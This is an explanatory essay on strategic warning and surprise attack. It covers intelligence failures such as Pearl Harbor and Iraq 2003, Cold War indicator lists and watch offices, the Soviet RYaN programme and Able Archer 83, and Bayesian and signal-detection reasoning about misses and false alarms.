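# Strategic surprise despite available warning signs

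## What strategic warning is and the two ways it fails

Strategic warning is notice that somebody is preparing a hostile act or a major shift in power, given early enough for a government to change its policy or military posture. States keep intelligence services largely to provide it. These services can fail in two ways, by giving no useful warning of a coming attack or by warning of a threat that does not exist. The United States has had a famous failure of each kind.

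On 7 December 1941 aircraft and submarines from a Japanese fleet attacked the American naval base at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii and took it completely by surprise. American codebreakers were reading secret Japanese messages at the time, and Northridge's *Pearl Harbor Estimating* describes many omens in the preceding weeks that pointed to war "and even to this attack". Yet the war warnings that Washington sent to the Pacific that November did not name Hawaii as a target. In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies made the reverse mistake when they told Congress, with confidence, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, and their search teams found neither the stockpiles nor the programme. According to an account quoted in *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis*, a political scientist's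 post on the blog Duck of Minerva, the agencies' estimate was central to the official case for invasion, but the public campaign for the war had begun before they wrote it.

The study of such episodes began with *Pearl Harbor* (1962) by Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian at the RAND Corporation, who reconstructed the evidence as officials had seen it before the attack. Richard Betts, in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), argued that intelligence failures are inevitable and that leaders are more often at fault than analysts. Ephraim Kam's *Surprise Attack* (1988) examined the problem from the victim's side, starting with the individual analyst and moving up through the agency to the political leadership.

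### The terms

People who work on warning disagree about terminology. In *The Warning Renaissance*, a study of the American literature, Proctor (2024) found definitions of strategic warning based variously on how early it comes, how specific it is, and how senior its recipient is. He would drop the term, along with its usual counterpart, tactical warning, which is notice that a particular attack is imminent or under way, with its time, place or method.

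The distinction between strategic and tactical warning is worth keeping. Grabo, who spent thirty years as a warning analyst for the US Department of Defense, observed in *Warning Intelligence* that tactical warning depends on strategic warning. If nobody has concluded in the preceding weeks that an attack is likely, nobody has told the collectors to look for it, and whoever receives the last-minute report may ignore or misread it. She also thought that an intelligence service that first warns at the last minute has already failed, because there is almost no time left to move forces, let alone negotiate.

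Warning of a major shift in power differs from warning of an attack. *Anticipating Strategic-Level Surprise* (2013), a CIA training aid for analysts, distinguishes "sudden hostile action", which one actor plans and carries out, from what it calls tectonic transformation, which builds over years or decades, such as the rise of a new power or an industrial revolution. People usually know the cause of such a transformation but fail to grasp its scale. There may be no attack for tactical warning to detect.

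An indicator is an event that one expects to see if an adversary is preparing a given action. An army that means to invade, for example, will probably cancel leave and move fuel and field hospitals towards the border. When one of these things happens, Grabo calls it an indication. Armies cancel leave for other reasons too, and she liked the word because it means a symptom or a suggestion, well short of a certainty.

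Wohlstetter uses "signal" for evidence that points to the event that is coming, and "noise" for evidence that is irrelevant or points elsewhere. Noise need not be false. Before Pearl Harbor, much of the noise pointed to a southward advance that Japan did launch.

Most analysts treat a threat as capability plus intention, or what an actor can do and what it has decided to do. Intention is usually harder to judge. Grabo, quoted by Proctor, judged that warning had failed more often from lack of political perception than from lack of military evidence. An official American task force gave part of the reason in 1992, when it noted that a foreign leader may not have made up his mind in the early stages of a crisis, which leaves analysts no decision to report. An old piece of advice is therefore to plan against what the enemy can do and ignore what he wants. Following it reduces the chance of surprise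 but leads to false alarms, because many states could attack a neighbour on any given day and hardly any do. Capability can also be hard to judge, as it was in Iraq, where the agencies were wrong about the weapons themselves.

A miss is the absence of warning before an event that happens, and a false alarm is a warning of an event that does not happen or a capability that does not exist. Given the same evidence, a service that warns at a lower level of suspicion will miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms, and one that waits for stronger evidence will do the reverse. Reducing both errors at once requires better evidence or better judgment.

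An analyst can look accurate by never warning at all. Betts repeats a story about a researcher at the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950 who told people worried about war each year that there would be none. "I was only wrong twice," he said. He was right in about 96 percent of those years, but he failed to predict either world war.

Writers disagree about which error does more harm. Among those Proctor reviews, one holds that people forgive a false alarm much more readily than a miss, while others answer that either can do damage and that repeated alarms dull the reaction to the next one. The false alarm over Iraq in 2003 is evidence against the first view. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, names the memory of Iraq as a significant reason why Paris and Berlin dismissed American warnings before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. If she is right, the false alarm helped cause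 other governments to miss a threat to a different country nineteen years later.

### The chain of warning

A warning must pass through several stages before it is useful. First, someone must collect evidence, such as a satellite photograph, an intercepted message or an agent's report. Someone else must process it, which means decrypting, translating and sorting it and sending it to the right analyst. The analyst then interprets it, mostly by choosing between rival explanations of the same facts. That judgment must reach people with the authority to respond, and they must believe it and act while action can still make a difference.

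Proctor notes that a CIA study called this a "fragile chain of warning", because a failure at any step makes the whole chain fail. If each of the six links held nine times out of ten, independently of the others, all six would hold with a probability of 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. The system would deliver a useful warning only slightly more than half the time, even though each part looks reliable.

The later links get less attention than they deserve. Grabo held as an axiom that a warning is useless if it exists only in the analyst's mind. The decision-maker must know that he has been warned and must trust the people warning him enough to act. Henry Kissinger, the American national security adviser and later secretary of state, reputedly complained, "You warned me, but you didn't convince me." Even a convinced leader may hesitate because acting has drawbacks. Ikani points out that before the war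 of October 1973, Israel's leaders received warning but were reluctant to mobilize because it would hurt the economy and might push Egypt and Syria into preparing for war themselves. She also describes a point after which each hour of delay makes a warning less useful, because forces take time to move.

Betts stressed that analysis and decision influence each other and do not simply follow in sequence, so the chain is a simplification. The expectations of leaders and analysts also determine where collectors look. Grabo thought that the Americans could have avoided the disaster at Pearl Harbor if they had used all their available reconnaissance to search for the Japanese fleet. On its own, that is a failure of collection, but she noted that such failures often stem from a poor assessment of the threat, since people do not send aircraft to look for a fleet they do not expect.

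A false warning does more harm when leaders receive it, believe it and act on it. In 2002 the mistaken estimate on Iraq reached its intended readers, and enough of them believed it. A reform that makes leaders quicker to believe their analysts will therefore do harm when the analysts are wrong, even though it will help when they are right.

With these links in mind it is possible to say roughly where each of the best-known cases broke.

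- Pearl Harbor, 1941: interpretation failed, because the pieces lay in several agencies and, as Wohlstetter found, nobody at the centre had put them together.
- The German invasion of the Soviet Union, June 1941: belief failed, since Stalin had repeated reports of the buildup and would not accept what they meant.
- Israel, 1973: interpretation failed first, as analysts watched Egyptian and Syrian forces mass and held to the view that war was improbable, and slow action then made it worse.
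- Kuwait, 1990: interpretation failed on intention, because most of those who saw Iraq's divisions gather at the border took them for a bluff.
- India's nuclear tests, 1998: collection failed, because the Indian team knew that American satellites were watching the site and hid its work from them.
- Iraq, 2003: interpretation failed in the opposite direction, as analysts filled the gaps in thin evidence with the assumption that the weapons were still there.
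- Israel, 2023: the break came high up, for IDA, the Institute for Defense Analyses, concludes that military intelligence had both strategic and tactical warning of a large Hamas attack and that numerous junior analysts and border sentries raised the alarm.
- Ukraine, 2022: belief failed in Paris and Berlin, though not in Washington, where the government accepted what its own services told it.

Listing one failed link per case is a simplification, because in most cases more than one failed. Still, only India among these eight cases is well described as a simple lack of information.

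### Why the right sign looks obvious afterwards

After nearly every surprise, somebody produces a report that should have warned of it. The report is usually genuine, but everyone now knows which event to match it to. People who know how something turned out overestimate how foreseeable it was, an error psychologists call hindsight bias.

Hindsight is almost built into the term "signal", because a signal is evidence of the event that actually happens, and nobody can apply that test beforehand. A warning desk might receive 1,000 reports in a month, of which 20 fit an attack on a certain port. After the attack, an investigator gathers those 20 into a damning file. The day before, the same 1,000 reports would also have included 20 that fit an attack on a different port, 30 that fit a move against a neighbouring country, and several hundred that fit nothing in particular. The investigator has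 no reason to gather those other reports, but the analyst had to deal with all of them at once.

Real clues are also harder to interpret than the ones in this example. The CIA describes them as obscure, irregular in their timing, and often at odds with most of the other material coming in. The people who receive them have also learned from long stretches of normal behaviour to expect more of the same. Writing about the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Hoover Institution cautions that viewing evidence in hindsight, apart from everything else available at the time, can lead to simplistic conclusions. Wohlstetter's remedy was to consider the clues alongside the rest of the evidence, and it is still the right one. Judging a warning failure fairly means asking whether, on the day before the attack, there was any more or better evidence for the real target than for the others.

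Hindsight also makes critics of false alarms look more perceptive than they were. After search teams found nothing in Iraq, every doubtful source and caveat in the estimate stood out. Ikani cites the political scientist Robert Jervis's point that people generally judge a warning by how things turned out, and forget that an analyst can be right for bad reasons or wrong for good ones.

None of this excuses every failure. If IDA is right about 2023, people inside the Israeli system recognized the danger and said so at the time, so identifying that signal did not require hindsight.

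### Why the known cases are a skewed sample

Books on warning also favor failures, because failures lead to official inquiries. Congress held hearings after Pearl Harbor, and the American intelligence agencies wrote a post-mortem on why warning had failed before the 1973 war. In *Combating Surprise*, Batchelder quotes the post-mortem's verdict that the agencies' own analysis was "quite simply, obviously, and starkly—wrong". Such documents give historians hundreds of pages to work with.

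A successful warning may leave almost no evidence that it worked. If analysts predict an attack, the government mobilizes, and the enemy calls off the attack because he has lost surprise, the prediction turns out false. Betts takes this paradox from Avi Shlaim, a historian of the 1973 war, who pointed out that such a success would discredit the analysis that produced it. Unless the other side's archives open, nobody can prove that it wasn't a false alarm. Secrecy reduces the evidence further, since services have more reason to protect a method that worked. Studies of failures can be kept secret too. RAND's *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019) recounts that the Pentagon at first declared Wohlstetter's study of Pearl Harbor classified, and for a time she could not read her own research.

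Many false alarms are probably missing from the record too. When a warning comes to nothing, usually no one finds out whether the threat was imaginary or was real and then abandoned. Iraq is a rare exception because an occupying army could check whether the threat was real.

Gat (2024), in *Strategic Surprise—Always?*, claimed that every attempt at surprise in the twentieth century succeeded. *Strategic Surprise* (2025), a reply from INSS, the Israeli research institute that had also published Gat, objected that averted surprises should be counted too. Its prominent example is the fall of the Shah of Iran in 1979, which surprised the United States but not Israel, because the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had given warning. The example is weaker than the objection, because a revolution is not a surprise attack and nobody was trying to spring it on either country. But the objection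 does identify the weakest part of Gat's claim, which is how attempts are counted. An attacker who gives up when he sees the defender mobilize may never appear on the list of attempts, and a list that omits such cases will show surprise succeeding nearly every time, however good warning is.

The famous failures cannot show how often warning fails, because they leave out the cases where it succeeded. Taken only as a group, they are also poor evidence for causes. CIA's training aid rests on a review of more than two dozen cases, all of them surprises. Even if most of them featured scattered evidence and entrenched assumptions, the quiet years and the successful warnings may have featured them just as often. A single well-documented case can still show, step by step, how people who held the evidence came to the wrong conclusion.

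## How indicator lists and watch offices worked in the Cold War

Pearl Harbor had shown that several agencies could hold evidence of a coming attack without anybody putting it together. From 1948 the United States and its allies tried to make that work routine. They listed in advance what an enemy would have to do before going to war, and they set up offices to watch for those steps.

### The watch offices

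The first indicator lists came out of a scare over Berlin. After the communist coup in Prague in February 1948, British and American analysts looked for signs that the Red Army would move on Berlin next, and the British shared a checklist they had made for judging Soviet intentions in East Germany. According to *The Origins of Indications Intelligence* (Sayle, 2025), American officials drew up a much longer list of 112 indicators and sent it to London, where the Joint Intelligence Committee cut it to 81.

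The agencies took longer to agree on who should read the list. The State Department proposed a joint watch committee in early 1949, but the CIA resisted because it regarded the task as its own. Instead, each agency named two "Check List officers," who were to meet informally. By January 1950 the Army had decided this was not enough, and officials were still negotiating a charter for a formal committee when North Korea invaded the South that June. By the end of the year, a Watch Committee was producing a weekly report. In 1954 it gained a permanent staff, the National Indications Center.

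Patton, in *The Monitoring of War Indicators*, described the routine as it stood in the late 1950s. The Center had a staff of 25, including colonels and naval captains from the main agencies, and kept an intelligence officer on duty around the clock. From Friday to Monday the staff and the agencies screened incoming reports. The staff drafted an agenda on Monday afternoon, and each agency held its own meeting on Tuesday. On Wednesday morning the committee's senior officers reviewed the evidence for two or three hours and wrote their conclusions at the table. Analysts commented on the draft report on Thursday, and the printed version went out on Friday. Patton admitted this was ponderous, but it got people used to arguing the issues out together. The committee sometimes sent a conclusion to the White House less than an hour after its chairman had called it to meet.

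Analysts also needed to know what their own side was doing. An American operation could set off a Soviet alert, and an analyst who had not heard of the operation might mistake the alert for preparation to attack. CIA officials raised this problem in 1954. The National Security Council agreed to tell the committee about significant American actions abroad, although the Joint Chiefs of Staff could still keep their war plans secret.

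According to an official estimate in 1954, the system could give between thirty days and six months of warning if the Soviet Union mobilized before a full-scale attack, but by 1957 there might be only a few hours of warning, or none until the bombers appeared on radar.

The committee lasted 25 years. Critics mainly complained that its reports tended to contain only what every agency could accept, which CIA's *Changes in the Strategic Warning Mechanism* (1975) calls the "least common denominator approach". In March 1975 a Strategic Warning Staff of ten analysts took over. The staff could offer its own interpretation and note major disagreements, and the official in charge could send a warning straight to the president if time was short. A single senior official, the National Intelligence Officer for Warning, later took charge of the national warning effort, while the agencies and military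 commands ran alert centres day and night.

American forces grade their readiness on a separate scale of five defense conditions, from DEFCON 5 in normal times to DEFCON 1, and units must make specific preparations for combat at each step up. Watch conditions, or WATCHCONs, were introduced later and grade how threatening the indications look and how closely intelligence services should watch. Raising a watch condition mainly puts more analysts and sensors to work, so commanders can do it on weaker evidence than they would want before readying bombers. American and South Korean forces went from WATCHCON 3 to the more serious WATCHCON 2 in May 2009, shortly after North Korea tested a nuclear device.

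### Making an indicator list

*Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002), first written in the early 1970s as a classified textbook for intelligence officers, is the fullest account of the method by someone who practised it. Grabo began with what any attacker must do, which is supply his forces, move or at least alert them, and give the order to attack. Analysts then add what they know of the particular country's military doctrine and what it did the last time it went to war or came close. Crises that ended in fighting are the most useful guide, because when a crisis fades away, nobody can be sure which of the preparations were real.

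The next step is to turn each action into something a person or sensor could observe. "Mobilization" is too vague to look for, so a good list might break it into a dozen separate events. The examples below follow Grabo's discussion, with some harmless explanations added.

| What the attacker must do | What an observer might see | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Call up reserves | Reservists kept on beyond the legal peacetime limit | Ordinary training, if the call-up is short |
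| Move fuel and ammunition forward | Too few rail cars, requisitioned trucks, civilian fuel shortages | A harvest, a bad winter, a large exercise |
| Prepare for casualties | Field hospitals, blood drives, doctors called into service | An epidemic or natural disaster |
| Plan and command the operation | Generals absent from their usual duties, a surge in military communications | A major exercise |
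| Bring units to full readiness | Routine training stops and troops return to base | Fear of being attacked |
| Prepare to fight at the front | Interpreters and prisoner interrogators join front-line units | Very little |

Grabo considered supply a valuable indicator because modern armies need enormous quantities of it and no commander believes he has enough. Japan's intelligence service used this indicator well in 1945. It had estimated that the Soviet Union would have to devote the Trans-Siberian Railway to military traffic for at least 100 days before it could attack the Japanese in Manchuria. By late July the trains were carrying almost nothing but supplies and support troops, so the Japanese correctly inferred that the combat units were already in place. They concluded that an attack could come at any time after 1 August, and it came on 8 August with no further warning.

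Analysts have to rank the indicators on their list. Patton's colleagues sorted them by lead time into four stages, from long-range preparations, such as building up a particular capability, to steps taken immediately before an attack. Grabo reported that most lists had since dropped these stages because they misled people. The Soviet Union prepared in just a few days to crush the Hungarian revolt in 1956, whereas some of the units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had been waiting near the border since May.

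Ranking indicators by rarity has held up better. Grabo's list put the attack order and the plan at the top, followed closely by steps that armies hardly ever take in peacetime, such as mining the approaches to their ports or releasing nuclear weapons to field commanders. A single report of such a step can matter more than dozens of reports of troop movements. She also wanted lists to include events that nobody expected to detect, because a collector might detect one by chance.

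A list of several hundred indicators is of little use to a person standing in a street in Moscow, so Patton's office planned shorter lists for particular sources. One was for American embassy staff, who might notice during their normal day that some subway stations had closed or that fire engines had left their stations, both possible signs of civil defence preparations. Another was for travellers looking out of train windows. A Canadian plan of 1953 would have given every research officer a master list and a stock of index cards. An officer who came across a relevant item would fill in a card, mark it urgent and send it to a central staff.

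The final step is to report what has changed. Grabo's favourite tool was a chronology that listed every odd event by the date it happened rather than the date it was reported. Reports of the same decision can arrive weeks apart and in the wrong order. A chronology may show that an army cancelled leave, bought medicines and moved its trucks in the same three days. Patton's system was meant to warn in stages as such a pattern began to form. Analysts would first report their unease, then say what further events would make war likely, and give an unqualified warning only when they were convinced.

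### Where the method broke

People using an indicator list can be tempted to simply count ticks. State Department officials worried about this from the beginning, fearing a "mechanical handling" of the work. A CIA official who admired the Air Force's wall display of indicators still thought the board was "incipiently dangerous" on its own. There were also proposals for a machine that would store weighted indicators and give a "temperature" reading of the danger. Patton was reluctant because the reports were uncertain and the weights even more so.

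Counting ticked indicators fails because even a real mobilization involves only a small part of a comprehensive list, and observers see only a small part of that. Ten ticks out of two hundred might mean war or an unusually busy month in peacetime. It matters more which ten they are, and how much more likely each is before a war than in peacetime (its likelihood ratio). "The mere ticking off of items on an indicator list has never produced warning," Grabo wrote. She suspected that analysts seldom looked at their lists after making them, and that much of the value came from making them, because it forced analysts to learn how the other side would go to war.

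A list also reflects a guess about what the enemy will do. The early American lists treated the Soviet Union, China and their allies as a single bloc, and analysts had to write separate ones as the differences became clear. Patton conceded that his colleagues had nothing satisfactory for missiles, which need far less visible preparation than an army. Analysts could also study the listed signs well and still predict the wrong event. In the summer of 1961 they studied the indications around Berlin carefully and judged that the communists would probably stop refugees from reaching the city from East Germany. On 13 August the East Germans closed the border inside the city instead. Israel also had trouble with an indicator model before the Hamas attack of 2023.

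Even a well-chosen indicator can become less useful as what counts as normal changes. Euan Davis, in *A Watchman for All Seasons*, gave the example of the Soviet navy in the Mediterranean. Before the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, it kept no surface squadron there year-round. A few years later a squadron was always there and slowly growing, and it no longer alarmed anyone.

A watch office can also easily mistake a lack of information for a lack of threat. An office that reports no threat will usually be right, like the Foreign Office researcher who forecast peace every year, and Grabo noted that this holds even when the office has received no information. In 1962 the Soviet Union assembled thousands of troops and the equipment of whole missile regiments for Cuba, and no rumour of this reached the West from inside the country. American intelligence noticed only once the ships were at sea.

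Analysts argued most about whether warning should have its own staff. The argument for one is that during a crisis, ordinary analysts are so busy writing daily reports and briefing their superiors that they have no time to reread what came in two months earlier. Patton wanted a small group who would think only about warning. The CIA's analytic directorate long held instead that "every analyst is a warning analyst", according to the introduction to a paper by Jack Davis (2003). Grabo herself admitted that warning specialists could be "rather ignorant on the specifics" that regional and technical experts knew. A separate staff can also get a reputation for alarmism, and then the experts stop listening to it.

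Grabo answered with an example from Vietnam. In 1964 and 1965, the analysts who kept the official count of North Vietnam's forces wanted specific evidence of each new unit and accepted only a very small increase. Warning analysts had little beyond Hanoi's public appeals for recruits, but they argued that the army might have doubled, and a year later the agencies accepted that they were right. Grabo was defending her own profession and chose examples that favored it, but this one shows what can go wrong when the people with the strictest standard of proof can veto a warning. She wanted to keep that standard but let both judgments reach the people in charge.

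### Operation RYaN

The Soviet Union had the same fear and built a similar system. In 1981 the KGB, its main intelligence service, began a worldwide effort to detect preparations for a surprise American nuclear strike. The effort was called RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". Documents from the archives of the Stasi, the East German security service, later showed how it worked. Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War* describes a catalogue of 292 indicators, many of them about activity in and around government buildings in Washington, including the White House parking lot. The catalogue, the KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984), covers political and military activity, the behaviour of Western intelligence services and civil defence.

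In February 1983, KGB headquarters sent its London office a top-secret telegram that made the search for NATO's attack preparations a "permanent operational assignment" and gave instructions on what to report. The telegram became public in 1991 through Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who had been spying for Britain. It is still the most comprehensive account of the operation, according to Unredacted (2014), the blog of the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington.

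Much of this was sensible in theory, since officials preparing for a nuclear war probably would work late and leave their cars parked outside. But a full car park is a useful sign only to an observer who knows how full it usually is. Some of the indicators also showed that Moscow did not understand the places it was watching. The London officers had to look out for a rise in the price paid to blood donors, although donors in Britain are not paid.

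The incentives were a bigger problem than the list. Yuri Andropov, who led the KGB until 1982 and then the country, was sure that an attack was being planned and that his officers would find the evidence, and "so that is what they did," according to CrimeReads. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service, went over the system with KGB experts in August 1984. He wrote in his memoirs that he had found the work a waste of time, but that orders from above were not open to discussion.

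KGB officers could mislead their superiors without inventing anything. Suppose that 50 offices each watched 20 things, and that each thing had a 5 percent chance of looking unusual in a given month for some harmless reason. That would produce an average of 50 unusual observations a month even if nobody was preparing for war. If the officers sent those to Moscow and left out the 950 normal ones, headquarters would receive a steady stream of suspicious reports and couldn't tell how ordinary they were.

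American warning analysts also started from pessimistic assumptions. Patton wanted their working hypothesis to be that the Soviet Union was looking for a good moment to start a war. But he said anyone could legitimately challenge this in a given case, and the Watch Committee often reported that it saw no threat. KGB officers abroad had much less to gain from making such a report.

When Gordievsky told the British about RYaN, the Soviet specialists at MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, did not take it seriously at first. They found it hard to believe that the Kremlin could think NATO capable of striking first, and wondered whether it was all a trick to make the West disarm. This was mirror-imaging, the assumption that the other side sees things as the observer does. NATO's experts knew that the alliance was not planning an attack and had trouble imagining that anyone else could doubt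 it.

### Able Archer 83

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters staffs rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Tensions were high because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner in September, and the United States was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory within minutes. A KGB officer checking the exercise against a list of signs of nuclear war would have found several of them.

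The Week's *Newly declassified documents reveal how America missed a major nuclear war scare* reports that Soviet forces reacted to the exercise by raising their alert levels and suspending flights, and that the alert ended when the exercise did. Leonard Perroots, the head of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe, saw signs of the alert and advised against raising the US alert level in response. Whether by luck or judgment, this was good advice, because a matching alert would have given the Soviet watchers another real indicator to report.

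Historians still dispute how close Soviet leaders came to expecting an attack. The main document supporting the more alarming view is a secret report from February 1990 by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which concluded that the United States might have "inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger". The National Security Archive obtained the report in 2015 after a twelve-year fight. It considers the report the best evidence yet that the danger was real, partly because the board had unusual access to American intelligence files. The board also gave weight to Gordievsky, who had reported on the Soviet fears in early 1984. President Reagan came to a similar view at the time. According to National Security Archive documents, he wondered whether the Soviets were simply "scared of us" and wanted to discuss it with them face to face.

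The CIA's review in 1984 played the danger down. According to some of the reporting from those months, Moscow did not expect a military clash soon, despite its propaganda. Later critics have called the literature on the war scare an "echo chamber" of poor research. The Stasi's files on RYaN also provide little evidence of serious danger, since they do not address Able Archer, although most of what they reveal dates from 1984 onwards, after the exercise. Sergei Akhromeyev, a senior officer on the Soviet General Staff in 1983, told an interviewer in 1990 that he did not remember Able Archer but did remember being worried by Autumn Forge, the larger series of exercises that included it.

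RYaN is weaker evidence of panic than it looks. The KGB was still producing monthly reports in April 1989, long after relations had improved, so the reports could continue without acute fear at the top. The alert is harder to dismiss, but leaders who thought an attack unlikely might still have ordered it as a precaution. With full access to American files, the board could learn what Soviet forces did, but much less about what Andropov believed. The evidence supports a real alert and real fear among some Soviet officials, which were dangerous in themselves, but it does not establish that the leadership believed an attack was about to begin.

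## How much a warning sign should change a judgment

Grabo complained that nobody ever produced a warning by ticking off indicators, but this doesn't settle how much a single sign should count. That depends on how often the sign appears when an attack is coming, how often it appears when one isn't, and how common attacks are.

Suppose an army has massed near a border, and 1 percent of such buildups end in an attack. This 1 percent is the base rate, the rate of attack in comparable situations before the new evidence is considered. Analysts then notice the army setting up field hospitals. Armies do this in 90 percent of real preparations for an attack, but also in 30 percent of harmless buildups, such as large exercises. The sign is three times as likely if the threat is real, so its likelihood ratio is 3.

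### Bayes' rule

The rule for combining these numbers takes its name from Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century clergyman, and is simplest when written with odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A probability of 1 percent is the same as odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying by 3 gives odds of 3 to 99, or a probability of 3/102, about 2.9 percent. Counting cases gives the same answer. Among 10,000 buildups, 100 lead to an attack and 90 of those include field hospitals, but so do 2,970 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Of the 3,060 buildups with field hospitals, 90 lead to an attack.

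Most people expect a bigger change. *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance* (McClelland, 2011) gives the example of a drug test that catches 95 percent of users and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. If 2 percent of a company's employees use drugs, only 28 percent of those who test positive are users. Field hospitals are a much weaker sign of an attack than this test is of drug use, and attacks in the field hospital example are rarer than drug users at the company.

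A missing sign is also evidence. Field hospitals are absent from 10 percent of real preparations and 70 percent of harmless buildups, so if analysts look properly and find none, the odds of an attack fall by a factor of seven, and its probability drops to about 0.14 percent. Finding field hospitals would change the odds less, raising them by a factor of three.

Suppose analysts also see fuel moving forward and a surge in radio traffic, and that each of these signs also has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the three signs are independent, the odds become 27 to 99, a probability of about 21 percent. Independence here requires that one sign be no more common when another is present, both among real preparations and among harmless buildups. Signs can easily fail this test among harmless buildups, because a large exercise needs hospitals, fuel and radios all at once. If the three signs share one cause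 and always appear together, the second and third add nothing, and the probability stays at 2.9 percent. Most real evidence probably falls between these two cases.

In 1967 the CIA tried the method on a real case. Zlotnick's *A Theorem for Prediction* describes how analysts replayed the months before the Cuban missile crisis. They started in January 1962 with odds of 10 to 1 against the Soviet Union shipping strategic missiles to Cuba, then gave each new piece of evidence a likelihood ratio. They counted events rather than reports, so that several accounts of one event would count only once. For doubtful sources, they raised the likelihood ratio to the power of the source's reliability, which would cut a ratio of 3 to about 1.7 for a source thought to be right half the time. The odds were still 3 to 1 against missiles in mid-September, in line with what the agencies had actually told the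 government that month, and were even by the end of the first week of October.

However, the analysts already knew the outcome, and their result depended heavily on their starting odds. The evidence had multiplied the odds by ten. If they had started at 100 to 1 against missiles, the same evidence would have left them at 10 to 1 against. Zlotnick saw this problem and expected it to be common, because even a massive collection effort had produced evidence on comparatively few separate subjects.

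He also reported experiments at the University of Michigan in which students changed their minds too little. When their own readings of a crisis scenario implied odds of 19 to 1 in favour of war, they typically gave odds of only 2 to 1. Some of that caution may be sensible in an intelligence office, where reports often share a source or a cause. But the students also changed their minds too little when drawing poker chips from a box, where each draw was independent.

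A likelihood ratio also depends on which alternative an attack is compared with. In *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, Zlotnick imagines a big power moving troops towards a small neighbour. If the alternative to invasion is ordinary relations, the move looks alarming. But after weeks of threats and military alerts, the only believable alternative is heavy pressure that stops just short of invasion. A government applying that pressure would move its troops too, so the likelihood ratio falls to about 1. Some of the most dramatic signs may therefore hardly change the odds near the climax of a crisis.

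### When an alert is worth its cost

A probability alone doesn't settle whether to act. Suppose an alert costs C, whether or not an attack comes, and averts a loss of L if one does. At a probability p, a government that stays quiet can expect to lose p × L on average. If it gives the alert, it pays C. The alert is the cheaper choice when p × L is greater than C, or in other words when

p > C/L

This is the warning threshold. If C is 1 and L is 50, the threshold is 2 percent. Before anyone saw the field hospitals, the probability of attack was 1 percent, so the government was right to do nothing. At 2.9 percent, it should give the alert. A hundred such alerts would cost 100 in total and avert about three attacks, which would have caused losses of about 147. The government would therefore be right to give all 100 alerts, even though about 97 would be false.

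Governments often want more certainty than this. Copple (2024) argues in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* that the traditional division of warnings into "ambiguous" and "unambiguous" gives policymakers a false sense of security, and uses Pearl Harbor and the 1973 war to show the harm that seeking certainty can do. In the running example, four independent signs would raise the probability to only 45 percent. A government that insisted on better than even odds would need a fifth sign, and about four in ten real attacks would never show all five.

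### Better evidence and lower thresholds

Signal detection theory, which grew out of the military problem of spotting aircraft on radar, makes the trade-off between misses and false alarms measurable. It separately measures discrimination (how well an operator and his equipment can tell aircraft from clutter) and threshold (how strong a blip must be before he reports it).

The table uses the running example to compare the results over 10,000 buildups if analysts watch for one sign or three independent ones. The total penalty is 1 for each alert plus 50 for each missed attack.

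| When analysts give an alert | Attacks caught, out of 100 | False alarms, out of 9,900 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching one sign: when it appears | 90 | 2,970 | 3,560 |
| Watching three signs: when any one appears | almost 100 | 6,504 | 6,609 |
| Watching three signs: when at least two appear | 97 | 2,138 | 2,376 |
| Watching three signs: when all three appear | 73 | 267 | 1,695 |

Analysts who watch three signs and require two of them catch more attacks and raise fewer false alarms than analysts who watch one sign, because the extra evidence improves their discrimination. Changing how many of the three signs they require only changes the threshold. Requiring fewer signs catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms.

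The usual measure of discrimination is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). To calculate it, one converts the hit rate and the false alarm rate into standard deviations on a bell curve and subtracts the second from the first. It is 1.8 for the single sign and between 2.5 and 2.7 for the three signs, whichever threshold the analysts use.

The best threshold depends on the stakes. If the loss from an attack, L, is 50, it is better to wait for all three signs, because two signs without the third leave the probability of an attack at only 1.3 percent. If the loss is 100, the threshold drops to 1 percent and two signs are enough. The analysts then accept more false alarms because a miss would do more harm, but they are no better at telling real preparations from harmless ones.

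McClelland suspects that agencies also change their thresholds after a public disaster, and that the miss of 11 September 2001 helped produce the false alarm over Iraq. He also gives a naval example. In May 1987 the crew of the USS *Stark* tracked an Iraqi jet but did not judge it hostile, and it hit the ship with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. Fourteen months later the USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. McClelland admits he is speculating about the intelligence agencies, and two pairs of events can't establish a pattern. But in laboratory experiments people do change their thresholds when the relative penalties for misses and false alarms change.

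If he is right, an agency that catches more threats after a reform hasn't necessarily improved, because it may just be warning more often. To find out, someone has to count the false alarms as well as the hits.

### The cry-wolf effect

Earlier false alarms may lead people to stop trusting warnings, which is known as the cry-wolf effect. The threshold formula leaves this out, because it assumes that people respond to the hundredth alert as they did to the first. If each alert has a 2.9 percent chance of being real, a commander who receives twenty has a 55 percent chance of seeing only false alarms, which makes it hard for him to tell good analysts who warn at the right threshold from bad ones.

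Roulston and Smith's 2004 paper on weather forecasts, *The boy who cried wolf*, extended the cost-loss formula to include the chance that people ignore a warning. If q is the probability that they act on it, the expected cost of warning is qC + (1 − q)pL. When q is fixed, the best threshold is still C/L, because people who ignore the warning neither pay for protection nor benefit from it. But if false alarms lower q, the paper found that forecasters can do better by waiting for a higher probability before issuing a warning.

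Even a small effect can change when analysts should warn. In the case where an attack causes a loss of 100, they should warn when they see two of the three signs. But if the many false alarms lead commanders to ignore more than about one alert in fourteen, analysts would do better to wait for all three signs, provided commanders then responded every time.

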